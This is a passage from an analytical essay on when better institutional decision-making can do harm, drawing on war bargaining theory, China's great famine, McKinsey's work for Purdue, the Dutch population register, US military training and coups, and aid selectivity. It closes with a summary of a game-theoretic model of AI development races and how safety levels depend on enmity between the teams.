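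In the earlier example, two governments each expected to win, and a forecast they both trusted made peace possible. Fearon explains that such trust is hard to get because a government that admits it is weak gets a worse deal. It therefore has a reason to bluff, and its rival has a reason to disbelieve it. American investigators concluded in 2004 that Saddam Hussein had kept up some doubt about his weapons partly to deter Iran. To avoid misjudging his weapons, American analysts would have had to see through a bluff meant mainly for Iran.

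Commitment problems can cause a war even when both sides know all the facts. Suppose again that a province is worth 100 to either of two governments and that each would lose 20 by fighting, whoever wins. The older power has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war today, so it expects 70 − 20 = 50 from fighting. Its rival is growing, and by next year the older power's chance will be only 20 per cent. The rival could then expect 80 − 20 = 60 from a war and would refuse any smaller share, leaving the older power with at most 40. Both would do better with a permanent 60 to 40 division in the older power's favour than with a war today, from which the rival expects only 30 − 20 = 10. But the rival would have no reason to respect that division next year, so the older power attacks now. A better forecast does harm here, because a government that had failed to notice its rival's growth would have accepted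 the deal.

The economist Christopher Blattman extends this analysis in *Why We Fight* (2022). He stresses that most rivals avoid war because of its cost, and gives five reasons they sometimes fight anyway.

| Blattman's cause | Example | What better reasoning could do |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked interests | A ruler gains loot or prestige while other people do the dying | Little, and it may help the ruler choose more profitable wars |
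| Intangible incentives | A people wants revenge, or a leader wants glory | Little, unless reflection weakens the desire |
| Uncertainty | Neither side knows how strong the other is | Reduce it, if each side can check the other's claims |
| Commitment problems | A rising power cannot promise future restraint | Help design inspections or guarantees, but also reveal a reason to attack early |
| Misperceptions | Leaders overrate their own army or misread their enemy | Correct them directly |

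The judgments in the last column are not Blattman's. On this reading, better reasoning clearly removes misperceptions and partly removes uncertainty. It may also help with commitment problems, but only if somebody can enforce the resulting agreement. Counting the causes doesn't show how many wars each one explains, and several usually operate together. Blattman's remedies include trade between rivals, checks on leaders, enforceable rules and outside intervention, most of which work by changing incentives.

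The Iraq War fits several rows of the table. American leaders misjudged Iraq's weapons and the difficulty of governing the country afterwards, but they also doubted that Saddam would keep any promise to stay disarmed, and they personally bore little of the war's burden.

### Grain quotas and China's great famine

Between 16.5 and 45 million people died in China's famine of 1959–61, most of them in the countryside. Scholars generally agree that the harvest fell and that the government then took too much grain from the countryside. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, found that this could not be the whole explanation, because rural areas as a whole still had almost three times as much food as they needed to prevent mass deaths. The problem was how unequally the food was spread. Death rates were higher in regions that produced more food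 per person, but only in the famine years.

Meng and colleagues trace this odd pattern to how the government set grain quotas. It fixed each region's quota in advance, based on past harvests, and took a larger share from productive regions, aiming to leave peasants just enough to work. In an invented example, two provinces of equal population expect to harvest 400 and 250 kilograms per person. To leave everyone 200, the government sets quotas of 200 and 50. Both harvests then fall by a fifth, to 320 and 200. If officials still collect the full quotas, the richer province keeps 120 kilograms per person and the poorer one 150. If people start to die when they have less than 130, people in the richer province starve, although the average of 135 would have been enough for everyone. Officials who knew the true harvests and could change the quotas might have taken 120 from the richer province and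 nothing from the poorer, leaving everyone 200.

Meng and colleagues roughly estimate that this mechanism explains 32 to 43 per cent of the deaths. Officials at the time exaggerated harvests, so the researchers estimated production from weather, land and other data that were harder to falsify. They attribute the rigid quotas partly to weak state capacity, which made it difficult for the central government to learn about a bad harvest and respond to it. A government with better information and faster administration would probably have caused many fewer deaths.

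But error does not explain why the system left so little room to correct mistakes. The government had banned private grain stores and markets and stopped peasants from moving, so hungry people could not make up for a wrong quota by buying food or leaving. It also exported grain in exchange for industrial equipment. Its plan to leave peasants enough food to work resembles the attitude of Olson's settled bandit, who values his subjects for what they produce. The government also discouraged bad news. In the summer of 1959, the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Great Leap Forward, the campaign of rapid industrialisation behind many of these policies, and Mao Zedong removed him from his post.

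Meng and colleagues cite a study by Kung and Chen that attributes about 16 per cent of the deaths to political radicalism, which led officials to take more grain. This share and the other one do not reliably divide the deaths between error and zeal, because the causes may overlap and much of the death toll is outside both estimates. The rigid quotas were partly a result of political tension. Better harvest forecasts would have helped only if officials had dared to report them and their superiors had been willing to take less grain.

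### McKinsey and Purdue Pharma

The consultancy McKinsey advised Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin, from 2004 to 2019. In 2007 a Purdue affiliate pleaded guilty to misleading the public about how addictive the drug was. In 2013, as overdose deaths rose across the United States, McKinsey recommended ways to "turbocharge" OxyContin sales, mainly by concentrating sales visits on the doctors who prescribed the most.

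Purdue wanted to sell more pills, and McKinsey used prescription data to show it where its salespeople's time would bring in the most money. By any ordinary standard, this improved Purdue's decisions. Neither company needed to want anyone to become addicted. A firm that sells advice to almost any buyer can contribute to harm simply by leaving others to consider it.

In November 2020, the *New York Times* reported that McKinsey slides from 2017 had also discussed paying distributors a rebate for each overdose attributable to the pills they sold. McKinsey estimated that 2,484 customers of the pharmacy chain CVS would overdose or develop an opioid disorder in 2019. At $14,810 for each case, Purdue would have paid CVS about $36.8 million that year. CVS said that it never received such rebates. The sales plan already accounted for the predicted overdoses and addictions, so a more accurate prediction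 would mainly have improved the budget.

In February 2021 McKinsey agreed to pay $573 million to settle claims by 47 American states, the District of Columbia and five territories, without admitting wrongdoing. In December 2024 it agreed to pay another $650 million to resolve federal criminal and civil investigations. A former senior partner, Martin Elling, pleaded guilty to obstructing justice by deleting records. McKinsey has apologised for its work for Purdue, which had paid it about $93 million in fees. The settlements were far larger than those fees, so the work turned out to be a bad decision even commercially.

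Better foresight might have prevented the harm, but only because prosecutors and state governments later made the advice expensive for McKinsey. A firm that foresaw the lawsuits could instead have hidden the evidence better. The size of the harm is also uncertain. By the mid-2010s, heroin and illegally made fentanyl were causing a growing share of American overdose deaths, and the settlements do not measure how many people would have lived if McKinsey had refused the job.

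### The Dutch population register

Before the Second World War, Dutch municipalities kept a card on every resident for ordinary administration. The card listed the person's address and religion and went with them when they moved. Germany invaded in May 1940. According to EHRI's *General Introduction Part II*, a teaching text from a European network of Holocaust archives, the occupiers left daily matters to local civil servants wherever they could, in the Netherlands as in France and Belgium. In January 1941 the occupiers ordered Jews to register. Consider the Source New York, an educational site, notes that the authorities presented this as a bureaucratic formality. Jacob Lentz, the official who supervised the population registers, also designed an identity card that was very difficult to forge.

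*Anti-Jewish Policy and Organization of the Deportations in France and the Netherlands* (Griffioen and Zeller, 2006) reports that about 75 per cent of the 140,000 Jews in the Netherlands died in the Holocaust, compared with about 25 per cent of some 320,000 in France. France had not asked about religion in its census since 1872. The contrast makes it natural to suspect that the Dutch population register contributed to the higher death rate, and many writers on privacy cite the register as a warning.

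Historians offer several other explanations. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, the geography of the Netherlands made escape difficult. The country is flat and crowded, and its only land borders were with Germany and occupied Belgium. France had mountains, a border with neutral Switzerland and, until November 1942, a large zone without German troops. A German civilian administration with strong ties to the SS ran the Netherlands, while in France the German police depended heavily on the French police and on the Vichy government, which was readier to hand over foreign Jews than French citizens. France also had lists of Jews. The Paris police registered about 150,000 Jews in October 1940 and later used the file in round-ups.

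Good files mattered, but so did willing officials. In *The other side of the Anne Frank story*, Bovenkerk counts Dutch civil servants, and many police officers and train conductors, as part of the machinery of the Holocaust, and notes that they escaped punishment for collaboration after the war.

National percentages also hide wide differences in survival between places in the Netherlands, which Croes (2006) reports in *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival*. Croes thinks historians have paid too little attention to the German security police, who caught hidden Jews much more successfully in some areas than in others. A register that covered the whole country cannot by itself explain the local differences in survival.

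The register probably mattered most for people who stayed at home. By the museum's figures, about 107,000 Jews were deported from the Netherlands and only 5,200 of them survived, while two-thirds of the 25,000 to 30,000 who hid lived through the war. An accurate address made a person easy to find until they left it, and an identity card that was hard to forge made leaving more dangerous. But the two countries differed in too many ways for a comparison to show how many people would have lived if the files had been worse.

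### State capacity and mass killing

Studies of many countries can separate some of these influences, though they rarely measure decision quality itself. Most measure state capacity instead, a government's ability to carry out its policies, which combines skill with money and force.

*Military Capacity and State-perpetrated Killings during Internal Conflicts* (Chae, 2025) examined whether military capacity was related to the killing of civilians by 60 governments that fought rebels between 1990 and 2011. Chae recorded whether a government's forces deliberately killed at least 25 civilians in a given year of a conflict. The measure of military capacity combined the number of soldiers, total military spending and spending per soldier. Chae adjusted for the strength of the rebels, the intensity of the fighting, national income and other factors.

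On average, stronger armies were neither more nor less likely to kill civilians, but the effect depended on how democratic the state was. Raising military capacity by one standard deviation above its mean increased the predicted probability of such killings by about 28 percentage points in the most autocratic states and 10 points in states halfway between autocracy and democracy. In the most democratic states, it reduced the probability by about 9 points. Strong armies also killed more when the rebels represented an ethnic group that the government excluded from power.

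Chae argues that weak armies kill civilians out of desperation or because commanders cannot control their troops, while strong armies kill civilians when doing so serves the government and has few consequences for it. On this account, greater strength reduces the first kind of killing and increases the second. Bureaucratic capacity, which is closer to decision quality, was not clearly linked to killings overall but may have reduced those that did not target an ethnic group. These results are correlations from yearly national data and cover only countries already at war with rebels.

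Stronger bureaucracies seem to make a genocide or a politicide (the attempted destruction of a political group) more severe once a government has begun it. Uzonyi (2020) found this in *Bureaucratic quality and the severity of genocide and politicide*, and also found that the German case did not account for the result. This is compatible with Chae's finding on bureaucracy, because Uzonyi looked at how severe the killing became after a government had chosen to do it.

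Researchers disagree about whether weak or collapsing states are more likely to commit genocide or politicide. *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?* (Harff, 2003) studied 126 internal wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997, and found that 35 led to genocide or politicide. *State-Sponsored Mass Murder* (Krain, 1997) found that involvement in a civil war was the most consistent predictor of such killing. Results like these led many scholars to regard state failure as almost a precondition for genocide. But *State failure, genocide and politicide reconsidered* (Uzonyi, 2023) objects that common measures of state failure already include violence. Using a measure that counts only the collapse of central authority, and allowing for the possibility that atrocities weaken states, it found that state failure since 1946 has been associated with a lower likelihood of genocide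 or politicide. A government that has lost control of its officials and soldiers finds it hard to organise either.

Moderate state weakness offers less protection, because a government can get others to do the killing. Ahram (2014), in *The Role of State-Sponsored Militias in Genocide*, argues that a state's regime and capacity together influence whether it kills directly or works with militias. Rwanda's government, for example, used the Interahamwe militia in the 1994 genocide.

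Better information might prevent some deliberate atrocities. Uzonyi (2021), in *An Informational Theory of Genocide and Politicide During Civil War*, argues that a government is more likely to use mass killing when it is unsure whether it will win, because it can learn how strong the rebels are from how they respond. If so, a government with equally brutal aims but better intelligence about the rebels would sometimes have less reason to kill civilians. Ignorance can therefore be part of the motive for an intended crime, which complicates the division between error and intent.

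### Abilities that outlast a government

The Dutch officials who built the population register did not build it for the Germans. A reformer judging the Netherlands by its goals in 1936 would have seen a democracy with a strong case for better records. Reformers using either the targeted or the value-neutral approach would have approved the project. Neither approach allows for a change of government if reformers consider only present goals.

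Heldring (2025), in *The Cost of State-Building*, a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, tests this danger inside Germany. Prussia developed an effective local bureaucracy after 1806 and unified Germany in 1871, and its former municipalities remained better run than others into the twentieth century. Heldring compared municipalities within 50 kilometres of Prussia's old borders, on both sides. Formerly Prussian municipalities deported 36 per cent more Jews than the others, after adjusting for the number living in each place in 1939. The difference also appeared between stops on the same train, so the train's size, route or crew cannot explain it.

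The Prussian areas do not seem to have been more hostile to Jews beforehand. Heldring found no difference in 744 antisemitic incidents from before 1933, when party thugs acted without the help of local government. The Prussian municipalities also built roads and collected rubbish more efficiently, both before and after the Nazis came to power. Their officials had never organised a deportation before, but they did it well because they were good at administration. They updated addresses, drew up lists and arranged transport to the station, which was much like their ordinary work.

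Suppose, using invented numbers, that a register does 1 unit of good a year under a decent government and 49 units of harm a year under a murderous one. Over its lifetime, the register does net good only if murderous governments hold power for less than one year in fifty. A reformer would therefore have to judge the present government's goals and also forecast the politics of the next half-century.

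Some governments and citizens have taken this risk seriously. Heldring notes that fear of future abuse helped delay England's first census from 1753 to 1801. Foreign donors have often given it less attention. The United States spent about $150 billion building up the Afghan state. When the Taliban took power in 2021, they gained control of government systems that held Afghans' fingerprints and iris scans.

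Inheritance can also do good, as when a new democracy takes over competent tax offices and hospitals from a dictatorship. A government's bad aims today therefore do not prove that every improvement to its administration will do harm in the long run. The long-run effect depends on how long the ability lasts, who is likely to hold it, and how much more damage it can do in the wrong hands than good in the right ones. For example, a water board's skill in maintaining dykes is safer to pass on than a list of every citizen's religion.

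Heldring found that the effect was concentrated in places with more Nazi voters, more zealous district administrators, steeper hierarchies and more tenured officials, who had earned tenure partly through commitment to the service. This suggests that an institution's design, and the attitudes of voters and officials, affect how easily a later ruler can misuse it. But the evidence comes from one country, and the Nazis had made their persecution legal before asking officials to carry it out. Officials might have resisted plainly illegal orders.

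It is difficult to destroy an ability after the wrong government has inherited it. On 11 April 1944, at the request of the Dutch resistance, the Dutch government in London had aircraft bomb the building in The Hague that held copies of the identity-card records. *Afrekening met de 'Nederlandse paradox' in de Holocaust*, a Dutch commentary in Wynia's Week, puts the death toll at 62. Only part of the archive burned, and the raid came too late for the Jews whom the Germans had already deported. The government would have lost very little by leaving religion off the cards in the 1930s. The Germans could still have ordered Jews to register in 1941, but officials would have found it harder to identify families who ignored the order.

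## Can improvement be kept to the institutions it is meant for?

The bombing of the Dutch card archive came too late, because the wrong government already had the information it needed. Targeted improvement can prevent such cases only if reformers judge an institution's goals correctly, keep the new abilities from spreading to other institutions, and choose institutions whose goals will last. The United States has tried something similar on a large scale through foreign aid and military training, with mixed results.

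### Judging goals by conduct

The insurer that rewards managers for refusing valid claims is based on an example from Ian David Moss. In a comment on Vaintrob's essay, he asked whether a typical private US health insurer, which has an altruistic mission but predatory practices, counted as altruistic. Vaintrob replied that she had meant the goals institutions pursue in practice, admitted that she had been unclear, and suggested separate terms for stated and practical alignment.

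Stated goals are a poor guide because they are easy to adopt. Nearly every institution claims to serve the public, and one that hopes for a grant or free training has an extra reason to claim it. It is more informative to look at what an institution does when its mission conflicts with its income or power. For example, an insurer's bonus scheme is better evidence than its charter, because the company pays for the bonuses.

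Conduct can mislead too. Suppose independent reviewers check 1,000 refused claims at each of two insurers and find 300 wrong refusals at each, one because its staff are badly trained and the other because it pays its managers to refuse claims. If the reviewers told both companies what they found and returned a year later, the first would probably have retrained its staff, and the second would probably have found reasons to carry on. This approach separates error from intent, but it takes time and access, and a company that expects the reviewers back may behave well only until it gets the help it wants.

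Moss also described an approach that depends less on judging the whole institution. A reformer can work with one team, or on one policy decision, inside an organisation whose goals are poor, without trying to change those goals. For example, they might train a defence ministry's disease forecasters and leave the rest of the ministry alone. This is reasonable if the new skills stay with the forecasters.

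### Who adopts a new method?

Moss expects a tool open to everyone, such as Metaculus, to reach mainly well-meaning people, while Vaintrob starts by assuming that adoption is unrelated to goals, and neither of them had data.

*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) reports a follow-up of 73 randomised trials in 30 American cities. In each trial, a city department worked with behavioural scientists to write or revise a letter or email, such as a reminder to pay a traffic fine, and tested different versions on residents. The researchers later asked every department whether it still used the new wording, and only 27 per cent did.

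Good results made surprisingly little difference to whether departments kept a message. They kept 30 per cent of the messages that had a statistically significant benefit and 25 per cent of those that seemed to make things worse. Cities with a certificate for using data well were only slightly more likely to adopt messages than other cities, at 30 against 24 per cent. Adoption depended most on whether the city had been sending a similar message before the trial. Cities kept the new version in 14 of the 21 cases where they had, but in only 6 of the 52 where the message was new. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to inertia, since an existing letter already has staff and a schedule, whereas somebody has to organise a new one.

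The study did not measure the cities' goals, so it can't settle the dispute. It does suggest that reformers should ask which institutions already have a routine that the method would fit. An intelligence service that writes weekly threat assessments can easily add probabilities to them, while a small charity with no analysts would first have to hire one. If this pattern holds for forecasting, adoption may depend more on an institution's size and existing work than on its goals. That would be closer to Vaintrob's assumption than to Moss's, and it might even favour powerful institutions.

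City employees in the study thought that getting leaders to make adoption a priority would help more than stronger evidence. A ruler who fears a coup may also make better forecasting a high priority. But Moss may be right about new tools, which people mostly hear about from friends and colleagues.

### How methods spread

One reader of Aird and Shovelain's essay suggested asking how easily a tool could be used for harm, how likely it is to spread, and how well its first users can contain it. Methods can spread through publications, staff who change jobs, and consultants who sell the same advice to their next client. Rivals can copy what they see working, and software companies can build a method into products that anyone can buy.

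A method becomes harder to contain as more organisations use it. Suppose each trained organisation has a 2 per cent chance per year of passing the method to a particular secret police force, independently of the others. With 10 trained organisations, the police have about a 64 per cent chance of getting it within five years. With 50, the chance is over 99 per cent.

Skills that need practice and supervision spread more slowly than this. In one experiment that DellaVigna and colleagues list, only 14 per cent of 132 football makers in Pakistan adopted a more efficient way of producing balls. In another, consultants introduced 38 standard management practices, such as quality control, at Indian textile firms. Nine years later, the plants were using 46 per cent of the practices on average. The experimenters, including the economist Nicholas Bloom, found that many practices had spread to other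 plants owned by the same firm but few to other firms.

This is encouraging for a reformer who trains a good institution, but discouraging for one who trains a good team inside a bad institution. The defence ministry's disease forecasters work in the same building as the people who plan its wars, and may also share a career path with them, so training given to the forecasters could spread to the war planners.

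A supplier has more control when it provides a service and keeps the method to itself. It can then cut off a customer or restrict how the service is used, as some AI companies do when they limit how governments may use their models. A training course gives the supplier no such control, because the students keep what they have learned.

### Choosing countries for aid

Foreign aid offers a test of selection because donors have long argued about whether to concentrate money on well-run countries. Burnside and Dollar (2004), in *Aid, Policies, and Growth*, defended a finding that they had published four years earlier, that aid increased economic growth in countries with good policies and did little elsewhere. Their index of policy quality combined budget balance, inflation and openness to trade. In their preferred estimate, which covered 1970 to 1993, extra aid worth 1 per cent of national income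 changed annual growth by

−0.02 + 0.19 × policy score

percentage points. A country with a score of 2 would therefore grow about 0.36 points faster, while one with a score of 0 would gain nothing. The result gave donors a simple rule for spending their money.

Easterly, Levine and Roodman (2003), in *New Data, New Doubts*, rebuilt the data from the original sources. They filled gaps, added countries and extended the period to 1997, which raised the number of observations from 275 to 356. With the same statistical method, the 0.19 became −0.15 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. When they limited their data to the original countries and years, the original result returned. Of 20 variations on the wider data, only one gave a statistically significant result, which is about what chance would produce. They concluded that donors should be less confident that aid works under good policies,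 but they did not conclude that aid fails.

In their reply, Burnside and Dollar traced the change mainly to eight added countries. Jordan and Papua New Guinea, for example, had grown slowly despite fairly good policies and plenty of aid. They also divided the new data into nine groups. Countries with good policies and high aid had grown fastest, but the difference between them and countries with good policies and low aid was not statistically significant. Burnside and Dollar still favoured selection, partly because case studies suggested that corrupt governments waste aid. They may be right, but the statistical result depends on which countries are in the sample, so it is a fragile basis for allocating billions of dollars.

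The index is also a poor measure of a government's goals. A dictator can balance his budget, control inflation and trade freely while imprisoning his critics. Burnside and Dollar asked where money produces growth, and choosing countries on that basis is closer to selecting for competence than for value alignment.

The Millennium Challenge Corporation, an aid agency that the US Congress created in 2004, developed a test that came closer to measuring goals. For many years it scored poor countries on 20 indicators from outside bodies such as the World Bank and Freedom House, which rates political freedom. The indicators covered justice in government, investment in people and economic freedom, and included immunisation rates, girls' education and the ease of starting a business. On most indicators, a country passed if it scored above the median for its income group. It had to pass at least half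 the indicators, including the one on corruption and at least one of the two on political rights and civil liberties. The agency's board then chose among the countries that passed, also considering how much good the money could do there.

Unlike a reformer's private judgement, this method relies on what governments do, such as how much they spend on health, and a rejected government can see which indicators it failed. But the data are often a year or more old, and many countries score so close to the median that measurement error could decide whether they pass.

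### Training foreign officers

Military training is a closer parallel to improving decisions, because it gives people skills they keep. The United States has trained foreign officers for decades, partly to teach them respect for human rights and civilian control. *When human capital threatens the Capitol* (Savage and Caverley, 2017) examined 189 countries from 1970 to 2009. It found that training more officers through International Military Education and Training (IMET) and a smaller American programme raised the probability of a military coup.

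Savage and Caverley argue that training differs from other military aid because the recipient government cannot redirect it. A president who fears his own army can spend some of a donor's money on protecting himself from it, but when the donor sends a colonel to staff college, the knowledge, contacts and prestige belong to the colonel. He may also come home with a stronger sense that the army is a profession separate from the government. Training meant to strengthen the state therefore strengthens one group within it, whose goals may differ from the government's.

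*Training the Man on Horseback* (War on the Rocks, 2017) summarises research in which 5.3 per cent of countries that received IMET training in a given year had a coup attempt the following year, compared with 2.7 per cent of countries that received none. The odds were still roughly doubled after adjusting for other differences. In *Europe is training military forces in weak states*, Savage writes that the yearly risk rises from 1 per cent to 2 per cent in the average case. At those rates, the chance of at least one coup in a decade would rise from about 10 to 18 per cent.

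One objection is that the United States may train officers mainly in countries that were already likely to have coups. Savage and Caverley reply that a recent coup is the best predictor of another, and that American policy is to reduce training after one. Seymour and McLauchlin (2020), in *Does U.S. military training incubate coups in Africa?*, are unconvinced. They point out that so many ambitious officers train abroad that some coup leaders are bound to be among them, and that donors choose unstable countries because they hope to improve relations between soldiers and civilians there. They also cite a dissertation by Renanah Miles Joyce, who found that American training in Africa on average reduced both human rights violations and the army's involvement in politics.

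Later evidence narrows the claim. *Tracking the rise of United States foreign military training* (McLauchlin, Seymour and Boulanger Martel, 2022) presents a new dataset that covers 34 American programmes and more than 2.3 million trainees between 1999 and 2016, according to The World's *Undemocratic shifts for state control* (2022). The link with coups held for IMET but for none of the other programmes, including the regional centres that teach similarly senior officers. *Impact of Foreign Military Education and Training on Coups* found no link even for IMET between 1991 and 2012, although Savage and Caverley had reported one both during and after the Cold War.

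The link with coups persists only for IMET, so the evidence does not show that military training in general causes them. IMET may select or produce unusually ambitious officers, or the correlation may have some other cause. But IMET explicitly teaches respect for civilian control, so the finding weakens the case for combining skills with better values.

### Where the Leahy laws fall short

American law requires the government to consider conduct when choosing which foreign security units to assist. The Leahy laws, named after Senator Patrick Leahy and first passed in the late 1990s, bar assistance to a unit if there is credible information that it has committed a gross violation of human rights, such as torture, rape or extrajudicial killing. Before a training course, the American embassy checks the trainees and their units against its records, and State Department officials in Washington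 usually search further. A unit that fails can become eligible again if its government acts against the people responsible.

The laws apply to individual units instead of whole armies, so the United States can help a decent medical corps in an army that also contains a death squad. The laws have the same weakness as Moss's single-team approach, because officers move between units and take their training with them.

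The vetting also screens for past atrocities, so it does not identify officers who might later overthrow a government. War on the Rocks notes that recipient governments largely choose the trainees themselves. Even for atrocities, the check depends on somebody having recorded the abuse and identified the unit. If soldiers came at night, villagers may not know which unit they belonged to. A unit that operates where journalists cannot travel may have a cleaner record than a better-behaved unit near the capital.

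Outsiders could catch some of these mistakes if they knew whom the United States was training. Security Force Monitor, which turns the government's annual reports on training into a public database, says the government was years late with two reports covering 2021 to 2023.

Donors may not want the vetting to work in every case. The review article *Foreign Military Training and Coups d'État* notes that countries usually train foreign forces for their own security and strategic position. A donor that needs an ally therefore has a reason not to vet its forces too closely. Some former State Department officials accuse the department of applying the Leahy laws more leniently to Israel than to other countries, which the department has denied. A reformer who relies on a large institution for funding or access could be similarly tempted not to vet it closely.

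### Goals that do not last

Even a correct judgement can go out of date. The Millennium Challenge Corporation judged Mali well enough governed to sign a $461 million agreement with it in 2006. In March 2012 Captain Amadou Sanogo, who had trained extensively in the United States, led a coup against the elected government. The agency ended the programme early, which let it withhold the money it had not yet spent, but the American military had no way to take back Sanogo's training.

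Benin is a more recent example. *African Coups and the Elite-Forces Trap* (Trenkov-Wermuth and Noyes, 2026) describes it as one of the last democratic anchors in a region full of coups. The country built up a special forces group to fight jihadists in the north, with training and equipment from the United States and other partners. In late 2025 the authorities disqualified the leading opposition candidate and parliament lengthened the presidential term from five to seven years. On 7 December members of the special forces seized the national television station and tried to detain the president. Loyal troops defeated them within hours, with help from Nigerian air strikes.

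The government and the unit had both changed since the partnership began. A donor who had approved of Benin's goals a few years earlier would have seen its elected government become less democratic and its best soldiers lose patience with that government. Trenkov-Wermuth and Noyes argue that coups are more likely when elite units are strong and civilian institutions are weak. They want donors to make equipment and training conditional on fair promotions and on discipline that applies to favoured units too. Their examples from Guinea, Burkina Faso and Niger fit this account, but they do not compare these units with elite units that never rebelled.

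Giving help in stages can limit the damage if an institution's goals change. A reformer can offer a ministry a year of support, check how the ministry used it, and decide whether to continue. This works well for money, software subscriptions and visiting experts, but poorly for anything the ministry can keep.

### When selection is worth its errors

Choosing which institutions to help can be worthwhile even if reformers often misjudge them. Suppose a reformer can offer a method to 100 equally powerful institutions, of which 70 are beneficial and 30 are harmful. With the method, each beneficial institution would do 1 extra unit of good, and each harmful one would do 2 extra units of harm. Helping all 100 would do a net 70 − 60 = 10 units of good.

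If the reformer tries to help only the beneficial institutions but misjudges one in five of each kind, the method reaches 56 beneficial institutions and 6 harmful ones, for a total of 56 − 12 = 44. The table compares this result with those for other error rates and for a world in which only 10 of the 100 institutions are harmful. All the figures are invented.

| Approach | 30 harmful institutions | 10 harmful institutions |
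|---|---|---|
| Help everyone | +10 | +70 |
| Select, misjudging 10 per cent | +57 | +79 |
| Select, misjudging 20 per cent | +44 | +68 |
| Select, misjudging 40 per cent | +18 | +46 |

If *G* is the total good that beneficial institutions would do with the method and *H* is the total harm that the others would do, selection beats helping everyone when the share of misjudged institutions is below

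*H* / (*G* + *H*)

With 30 harmful institutions, this limit is 60/130, or about 46 per cent, so even rather poor judgement is better than none. With 10, it is 20/110, or about 18 per cent, so a reformer who gets one case in five wrong does slightly more good by helping everyone. The good lost by wrongly refusing 18 beneficial institutions is greater than the harm avoided by keeping the method from 8 harmful ones.

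Selection has less advantage if the method leaks to institutions that were turned away. In the first world, the reformer who misjudges one in five turns away 14 beneficial institutions and 24 harmful ones. If half of each group gets the method anyway, the total falls from 44 to 27. If all 24 harmful institutions get it and the 14 beneficial ones do not, the total is −4, which is worse than helping everyone. Selection therefore works badly for a method that harmful institutions are especially eager or able to copy.

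Institutions' goals can also change. If more than about a quarter of the 56 beneficial institutions turned harmful soon after learning the method, the programme would do net harm. Helping every institution would do worse, because it would equip the same ones and start with only 10 units of net good.

The calculation treats all institutions as equally powerful and assumes that checking them takes no resources. In practice, it matters far more to review a national army carefully than a village council, because one mistake about the army could cancel the benefits from dozens of councils. Checking institutions achieves nothing once a method is published, so the reformer's only real choice is whether to publish. That choice depends on what the method can do and who is likely to use it.

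## When better information makes a race more dangerous

Helping two governments with good aims judge their situation more accurately can still leave the world in more danger if they are rivals, because each one's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

### Free information for a single decision-maker

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a single decision-maker can never expect to lose by looking at free information. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) sets out the proof and finds earlier versions of the idea in work by Frank Ramsey, Janina Hosiasson and Leonard Savage.

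The ministry in the earlier example counts a needless evacuation as 1 unit of harm and staying through a flood as 9. With a 15 per cent chance of a flood, it evacuates, at an expected harm of 0.85. It then gets free access to a river gauge that reads high before 80 per cent of floods, but also on 20 per cent of the occasions when no flood follows. After a high reading, the chance of a flood is about 41 per cent, so the ministry evacuates. After a low reading, the chance is about 4 per cent, so it tells people to stay. The gauge reduces expected harm from 0.85 to 0.44, of which 0.17 comes from false alarms and 0.27 from missed floods.

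Without the gauge, the ministry has to choose one action to cover both readings. With it, the ministry can choose the best action for each reading, and it remains free to ignore the gauge. If *f*(*j*, *k*) is what action *j* contributes to expected value when the reading is *k*, the proof comes down to

Σₖ maxⱼ *f*(*j*, *k*) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ *f*(*j*, *k*)

The left side is the value of looking first, and the right side is the value of acting without looking. They are equal only if the same action is best for every reading.

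The theorem is about expected outcomes, so a misleading reading can still cause a bad decision in a particular case. It also assumes that the decision-maker has exact probabilities. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the result does not extend to people with imprecise beliefs.

Another condition, which matters more for rivals, is that learning about something must not change how it behaves. A rival government, unlike a river whose level is being measured, may change its behaviour when it knows what the other side has learned. In Fearon's account of war, for example, a government that correctly foresees its rival's growth may attack before the rival becomes too strong.

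### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this problem for teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works safely.

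A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who builds the AI, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own choice.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capabilities, and the follower is behind by a gap *d*. If the leader chooses a safety level *s*, the follower can accept defeat, which it values at *s*(1 − *e*). It can also overtake the leader by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*. It would then win, and succeed with about that probability. Overtaking is better for the follower when

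*s* − *d* > *s*(1 − *e*)

which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of *d*/*e*, or 1 if that is lower. If it took more care, the follower would overtake it, and if it took less, it would add danger without gaining anything.

This agrees with the formula Armstrong and colleagues give. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) derives the same formula as a special case of a more general model, and adds that the follower's safety level is 1 − *e* times the leader's. At these levels the two scores are nearly equal, so the leader cannot relax. The table shows the result for a gap of 0.3.

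| Enmity *e* | Leader's safety | Follower's safety | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |

If enmity is below 0.3, the probability of disaster stays at zero.

When enmity is 0.5, both teams are worse off racing. The leader's expected payoff is 0.6 and the follower's is 0.3. If both kept an agreement to take full precautions, the leader would still win, and the payoffs would be 1 and 0.5. But the follower could then break the agreement, lower its safety to just under 0.7, and win the race with a payoff of almost 0.7. Both teams know this, so unless they can bind themselves to the agreement, they race and get the lower payoffs.

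### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows all the teams' capabilities. In all three, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. A high μ means capability matters a lot compared with cutting corners.

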